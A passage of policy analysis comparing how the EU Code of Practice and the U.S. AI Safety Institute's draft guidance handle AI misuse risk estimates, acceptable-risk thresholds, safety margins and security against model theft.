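Besides testing capabilities, companies that sign the EU Code must gather information that does not depend on the AI model, such as incident records or expert interviews, and model how each risk could lead to harm. But their risk estimates need not be numerical. The European Commission gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable risk scores, alongside percentages and amounts of damage in euros. A company could therefore comply without calculating expected deaths or losses.

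The Code is also close to Koessler and colleagues' combined approach. Under the Code, risk levels must refer to capabilities and may include risk estimates, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must explain how these levels keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and it can proceed only if those risks are acceptable. Its safety margin must allow for tests that understate the model's ability and safeguards that attackers get around.

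The Code does not set a common limit on risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose how much risk they find acceptable, but must define their criteria in advance so that they cannot adjust them just before a release. This helps, but a company can still update its policy as long as it records how and why.

The Code is more specific about attackers who might steal a model. It requires security against insiders and against outside groups that closely match RAND's OC3 level, with budgets of up to €1 million. This sets a minimum for security but does not show how many such groups would misuse the model.

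A developer also needs more than capability tests to fully follow the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft. The institute writes that misuse risk "is not simply a function of model capabilities". It recommends considering how many malicious actors there are, what they want and are able to do, and how well society could defend itself. After adding safeguards, the company should assess the remaining risk, including how the planned release affects who can use the model. Cheap tests can still indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability and spare the company more expensive ones. The draft sets no numerical limit on risk, but it recommends a larger safety margin when the potential harm is more severe or the evidence less certain.

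In its draft, the institute tells companies to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. The Berkeley researchers' criticism of baselines could therefore apply to the draft.

The draft also suggests that companies compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models were released. If a company had predicted 100 AI-assisted attacks and investigators found 1,000, the company would have reason to revise its next estimate and reconsider its thresholds, even if the model's test scores had not changed.
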